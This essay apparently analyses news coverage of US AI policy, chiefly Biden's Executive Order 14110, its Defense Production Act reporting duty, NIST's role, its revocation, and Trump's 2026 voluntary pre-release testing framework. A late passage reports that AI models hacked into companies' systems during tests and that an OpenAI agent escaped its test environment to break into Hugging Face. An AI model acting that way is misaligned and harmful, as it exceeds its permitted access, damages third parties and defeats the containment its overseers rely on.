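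Reuters' paragraph on watermarking is less accurate. It explained that the Commerce Department's guidance on labelling AI content was meant "to make sure government communications are clear". According to the fact sheet, the main aim is to protect people from fraud and deception, and agencies label their own messages partly to set an example for companies. The order's definition of watermarking includes text, which the July pledge did not cover, although Reuters had reported that it did. But Commerce's guidance would not require companies to watermark anything.

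Only the final version mentions copyright. Mason and colleagues reported that the order directed intellectual property regulators and law enforcement agencies to address the use of copyrighted works in AI training. They added that writers and artists were suing technology companies, which relied on the fair-use doctrine in US copyright law. This was useful reporting, since the fact sheet does not mention copyright. It also suggests that Reuters had the full order by the evening and could have corrected the story's second sentence.

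### Tusk on enforcement

Bradley Tusk, who runs the venture capital firm Tusk Ventures, welcomed the order but told Reuters that it did not seem to have "a real enforcement mechanism". He also expected companies to hold back proprietary data for fear that the government might pass it to rivals.

He was partly wrong on both points, because the Defense Production Act provides what the order leaves out. Section 705 of the Act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. If someone defies a subpoena, a court can order them to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. Section 706 lets the president ask a court for an injunction.

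A $10,000 fine is trivial for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars training a model. Prison or a court order is a more serious threat, though prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was wilful. These penalties also apply only to a failure to report. A company that truthfully told the government its model could help make a biological weapon, and released it the next day, would have complied with section 4.2. Tusk's remark is a fairer description of the order as a whole. NPR likewise reported that the order generally lacked enforcement power, which White House officials wanted Congress to provide.

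On trade secrets, section 705 forbids officials to disclose information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, and officials who do so face the same penalties. The president can override this by finding that secrecy would harm national defence. Companies still had some reason to worry, because the law cannot rule out leaks or hacking. Reuters named the Act and printed both of Tusk's objections, but did not mention what the Act provides.

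### NetChoice on red tape

NetChoice, whose members include major technology platforms, called the order an "AI Red Tape Wishlist" that would keep new companies out of the market and greatly expand federal power. "Red tape" is a fair description of the order's effect on the government itself. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told a House hearing in March 2024 that he had counted 136 separate requirements in the order (The Washington Times, 2024).

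The claim about new companies is much weaker. The general reporting duty would have applied to a start-up only if it used several times as much computing as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and few start-ups could have paid for that. The biological threshold was low enough to affect smaller firms. The fact sheet also promised small developers technical help and resources. NetChoice's claim about federal power was stronger, as the legal argument over the Act later showed.

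IBM was the only AI developer whose reaction Reuters quoted. It praised the order for ensuring that "AI used by the United States government will be responsible AI", a comment on government purchasing that did not address the reporting duty. Reuters dropped the quotation from the later versions.

### Tegmark and the comparison with Europe

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, told Reuters that the US was "already far behind Europe" and needed "laws with teeth". In the next paragraph of the final version, Reuters wrote that a senior official "pushed back" against such criticism by saying that legislation was also necessary, which reads more like agreement than a rebuttal. It reads that way because Reuters had cut the official's first argument, included in the morning versions, that the order had the force of law. The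 official spoke on Sunday, before the order came out, and so was not answering Tegmark's statement, although the placement of the remarks makes it look that way.

Whether Tegmark was right depends on what he was comparing. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and on 30 October 2023 negotiators were still "putting the final touches" on it, as Boak and O'Brien wrote. The US was arguably ahead for a few months, because Biden's order set a date for mandatory reports from the developers of the most powerful models. But Europe was writing a statute, which is harder to undo than an executive order.

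Later events have supported Tegmark's view. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations face extra duties, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 exceeds that threshold. However, in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

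Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, told Reuters that he hoped to have AI legislation ready within months. The previous week, according to Semafor's *Biden to sign sweeping artificial intelligence order*, he had criticized the EU for acting too fast and warned that "if you move too quickly in this, you may screw it up". Reuters did not include that view, which would have answered Tegmark better than the official's response did.

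### Who was missing

The first sentence of the final Reuters story names consumers, workers and minority groups as the people the order is meant to protect, but the story quotes nobody who represents them, such as a trade union, civil rights group or consumer organisation. It also mentions OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta without quoting them, and describes the artists' lawsuits without quoting any artists.

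Other newsrooms quoted such people the same day. Boak and O'Brien quoted ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union, who attended the signing, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden official worried about facial recognition in policing and at the border. They also noted that the order appeared only to ask agencies to review their use of AI in criminal justice, while the EU planned to ban real-time facial recognition in public. Ifeoma Ajunwa, the Emory law professor who had criticised the July talks, told NPR that the order had no specific mandate for enforcement against discriminatory hiring software, which employers already used widely. None of the Reuters copies includes a similar objection about harms that were already happening.

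### Could the president use this Act for AI?

The main legal objection is that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for national defence, but Biden used it to investigate the risks of a commercial product. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group that sued for government records on the order, called this use unprecedented. Chilson told the House hearing that the president had no authority to impose such duties on private companies.

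Mehra (2025) made the case in most detail in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center. Section 705 lets the president collect information needed for "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. Mehra, then a law student at Yale, argued that every demand for information must therefore serve the Act's purpose, which is to make critical goods and services available for defence. Past presidents used the Act for minerals, pipelines, ventilators and vaccines, while AI was not in short supply. She added that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. She acknowledged that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, not presidential orders.

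Part of her argument rests on a misreading. To show that the reporting duty served aims remote from defence, she quoted passages about labelling AI content and about social harms such as bias, but these come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, not from section 4.2. The stated purpose of that section is to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure, wording that lawyers evidently chose to fit the Act. Section 705 of the Act also expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Her point about supply is harder to answer, since the government learns little about whether it can obtain enough AI from a report on whether a chatbot helps with bioweapons.

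No court appears to have ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, noted that Biden had used only the Act's power to gather information, and that Republicans still called this overreach. In February 2026 Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thought that Hegseth probably had in mind the Act's far stronger power to force companies to accept contracts, and that Biden's order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

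## NIST's new role and the fate of the order, November 2023 to 2026

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. While the order was in force, NIST wrote guidance and set up an institute to test AI models, and the Commerce Department began to demand reports from developers. During this period, Reuters continued to describe the order using sentences from its first-day coverage.

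### What the order asked of NIST

Section 4.1 of the order, in the Federal Register text, gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to do five things:

- write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI
- extend its guidance on secure software development to generative AI and dual-use foundation models
- start work on benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity
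- write guidelines to help developers red-team their models
- help provide test environments, together with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation.

The Energy Department had the same 270 days to plan its own tools for judging whether a model's output could pose nuclear, chemical or biological threats, or endanger critical infrastructure.

Most of this was ordinary work for NIST, which issues guidance that companies are generally free to ignore. The red-teaming guidelines were also voluntary, but they would have shaped mandatory reports, because section 4.2 required developers to report the results of tests based on them. NIST published final versions of the first two documents on the deadline, but its guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models was still a draft.

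Reuters' story of 30 October reduced all this to a sentence about agencies setting standards for testing, and did not name NIST.

### NIST in Reuters' stories

Reuters named NIST two days later in *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023), which covered a speech by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. She announced a US AI Safety Institute under NIST that would evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, help develop standards and work with a similar British institute. The order does not mention the institute, but Raimondo presented it as a way to carry out the order's priorities. That distinction became important when Trump revoked the order.

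The story is short and accurate about the institute, but it quotes only Raimondo and her department. Raimondo said that "the private sector must step up", and NIST (2023) gave details the next day, inviting organisations to join a consortium. Members would contribute expertise, models, data, equipment or space, and NIST would "rely heavily on engagement with industry". Companies whose models the institute might examine could therefore help to design the examinations. That may be unavoidable, since the companies have the models and much of the expertise, but an outside opinion would have been useful in the story.

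Raimondo also described the order more accurately than Reuters did. Her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, said the order directed her department "to ask frontier AI developers to disclose" their red-teaming, safety and cybersecurity measures for next-generation models. "Ask" is too weak for a legal demand, but the rest is close to section 4.2. The background paragraph at the end of the Reuters story again described developers as sharing test results "before they are released to the public". The Federal Register published the full order on the same day, so the reporters could have checked that sentence against either the order or Raimondo's remarks.

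In *Biden administration takes first step toward writing key AI standards*, Shepardson (2023) reported on 19 December that NIST wanted public comments by 2 February on how to test generative AI and manage its risks. He explained red-teaming more fully than the earlier Reuters stories had, tracing the term to American Cold War exercises in which the enemy was called the "red team". His example was the public hacking event of August 2023, where thousands of people tried to make AI systems misbehave. The White House had announced the event on 4 May, hours before its meeting with the chief executives. Shepardson quotes the White House calling the event a success but doesn't report what the participants found. He also leaves out AI developers' strongest reason to comment, which was the link between NIST's guidelines and the compulsory reports.

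### The reporting duty in practice

The Commerce Department had until 28 January 2024 to start requiring reports. The next day the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers "of the most powerful AI systems" to report vital information, especially safety test results, according to *Developers of 'powerful AI systems' now have to report safety test results* (Norman-Diamond, 2024). Owners of large computing clusters also had to report.

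Three months after the signing, Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told AP that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar". Section 4.2 of the order requires companies to report but sets no such bar. Officials were still describing the reporting duty as if it were a safety check, which partly excuses the reporters who did the same.

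Commerce then tried to make its reporting demands permanent. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which surveys the industries that supply national defence, ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed a rule that September. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced the proposal, which would have required developers to report in detail on much the same subjects as section 4.2.

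The bureau presented the rule as an extension of its defence surveys and planned to write it into the regulations that govern them. This was probably its safest legal basis, since the Defense Production Act expressly allows such studies.

Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule in the four months before Trump revoked the order. Companies had already filed reports, but the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* noted that little was known about how these confidential exchanges worked in practice. Outsiders cannot tell how many companies reported or whether the reports changed any decisions.

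### The same sentences, fifteen months later

Reuters reported the order's revocation in Shepardson (2025), *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*. Much of the story is background from earlier Reuters coverage, rewritten in the past tense.

| Reuters story | Developers share test results before release | Agencies set standards for "that testing" | Fears about generative AI |
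|---|---|---|---|
| Sandle and Shepardson, 1 November 2023 | yes | yes | not mentioned |
| Shepardson, 19 December 2023 | no | yes | lost jobs, upended elections, AI overpowering humans |
| Shepardson, 20 January 2025 | yes, in the past tense | yes, in the past tense | lost jobs, "other negative consequences" |

The December story shows how mechanical this reuse can be. Reuters kept the sentence saying that Biden's order directs agencies to set standards for "that testing", but dropped the previous sentence, which explained what the testing is. The phrase now follows a paragraph about fears of AI that doesn't mention testing.

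The error about release did more harm in January 2025 than in November 2023, when the sentence was background at the bottom of a story about something else. In the revocation story, it was the second paragraph and the main explanation of what Trump had abolished. Readers would have concluded that he had removed a check on AI products before they reached the market, when he had removed a duty to keep the government informed.

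Reuters' list of fears about AI changed too. In December 2023 Shepardson wrote that AI might "potentially overpower humans and catastrophic effects", a phrase with a verb missing. By January 2025 the wording was "other negative consequences". Saving space is a more likely reason than a change of mind, and the reference to elections was out of date anyway because the 2024 election had passed. The change is still odd, because the order counted the ability to evade human control among the dangers that could bring a model under the reporting duty, and the story about the order's end doesn't mention it.

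Other outlets described the order in similar or stronger terms. The technology site Neowin listed "Mandatory safety testing" first among the order's contents and wrote that companies "must conduct rigorous safety tests" and share the results before public release. Neowin credited Reuters for the news of the revocation but did not give a source for its description of the order. Biden had made a similar claim at the signing, so the wording could have come from many sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported that companies had to share details before release, but it added that this applied only to systems above a certain threshold, which the Reuters stories had left out.

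### What survived the revocation

Trump ended the reporting duty, but federal agencies had already finished much of what Biden's order required. "The reports have been written and the recommendations generated," Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had signed the voluntary commitments in September 2023, complained to the same paper about the order's length, but he would not name anything harmful in it and strongly agreed with some parts.

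The Reuters story quotes no comparable sources, only the Republican Party platform, which had promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation. Reuters usefully reported that Trump had left in place a separate Biden order on energy for AI data centres, issued a week earlier.

The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's order had not created, also survived the order's revocation. The summary above *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025), a short notice on the legal site Lawfare, was therefore too strong in stating that Trump had reversed the "creation of infrastructure for testing frontier AI models". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety".

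CAISI has since become the federal government's main AI testing unit, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. It works with companies to evaluate advanced models before release and informs the public about their capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic already submitted models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements to do so in May 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The pre-release testing that many stories had read into Biden's order therefore exists, but only by agreement. It is also politically fragile, as Gizmodo's June 2026 article describes a White House directive that limits the centre's role.

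### Trump's order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI security. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a company can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models.

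| Point | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | compulsory | voluntary |
| What the government receives | reports on training, security and test results | access to the model |
| When | continuously, from the planning of training | up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it |
| Main dangers | biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and others | cyberattacks |
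| Which models | published threshold of computing power | threshold from a classified benchmark; the head of the National Security Agency decides |
| NIST's part | writes guidance for the tests | gives advice |
| Power to stop a release | none | none |

Trump's order gives the government less legal power than Biden's but may let it learn more, because an agency that can run a model for a month does not have to rely on the developer's account of its tests. However, a company can decline, and "up to 30 days" sets no minimum.

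Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May, and the final order cut the review period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Reuters again published its story in stages. The first version, Rozen, Acharya and Shakil (2026), *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security*, has three paragraphs on cybersecurity and does not mention early access. It reports that agencies will develop "cybersecurity standards for advanced AI models", a loose description of a secret benchmark of how well models can hack. A fuller version, *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026), opens with the voluntary tests.

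This version is more precise about timing than Reuters' stories on Biden's order. Its opening sentence describes companies submitting models before public release, but the next paragraph explains that the 30 days end when a model goes to "organizations outside the government". That can happen weeks before public release if a company gives selected partners early access, as Anthropic had done with Mythos, the model whose hacking ability had worried Washington that spring.

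Reuters' final version, published on 3 June under the same headline, adds favourable reactions from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It quotes no critics or independent experts. Reuters also warned, without attribution, that testing "could hurt the industry's profits", a natural concern for an agency with many financial readers.

None of the three versions mentions Executive Order 14110. Biden's name appears once, in the final version, to explain that CAISI had a different name under him. Yet Reuters presented the story as a shift in Trump's AI strategy and contrasted the new order with his hands-off approach since returning to office. The clearest evidence of that approach was that he revoked Executive Order 14110's compulsory reporting requirement on his first day. A sentence on this would have given readers a much better sense of the size of the shift.

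PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) stated that the new framework "closely mirrors" a mandatory Biden-era requirement. That requirement was mandatory, but it was a duty to report, and Trump had not abolished a safety review, contrary to the article's title.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said that the framework was "complete by the deadline", as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Reuters' story, *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (Rozen, 2026), reported that the official did not immediately disclose the metrics, how the government would report results, or whether it would publish any.

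Rozen also explained why the tests mattered that week. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had reported that one of its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Reuters' 2023 stories had mostly lacked such concrete reasons for readers to care about government testing.

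The next day, three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). People briefed at the White House said that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art", a weakness shared by the scope clause in the voluntary commitments of July 2023.

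The secrecy soon led to criticism from the campaign group Protect Democracy and a lawsuit against federal agencies, which Hale (2026) covered in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) on 10 September and when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for Lawfare on 13 October. Conner asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

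On 29 September Trump signed another order, which makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Technology companies signed a separate accord at about the same time.

Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. Conner called it a "de facto" licensing system, as did the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The two articles are better counted as one opinion because Conner has led the think tank's work on technology policy. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. But that clause cannot prevent informal pressure, and the government's say in choosing trusted partners gives it some influence over who receives a new model first. Only the participants have seen the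 terms that determine whether companies can refuse without consequences.
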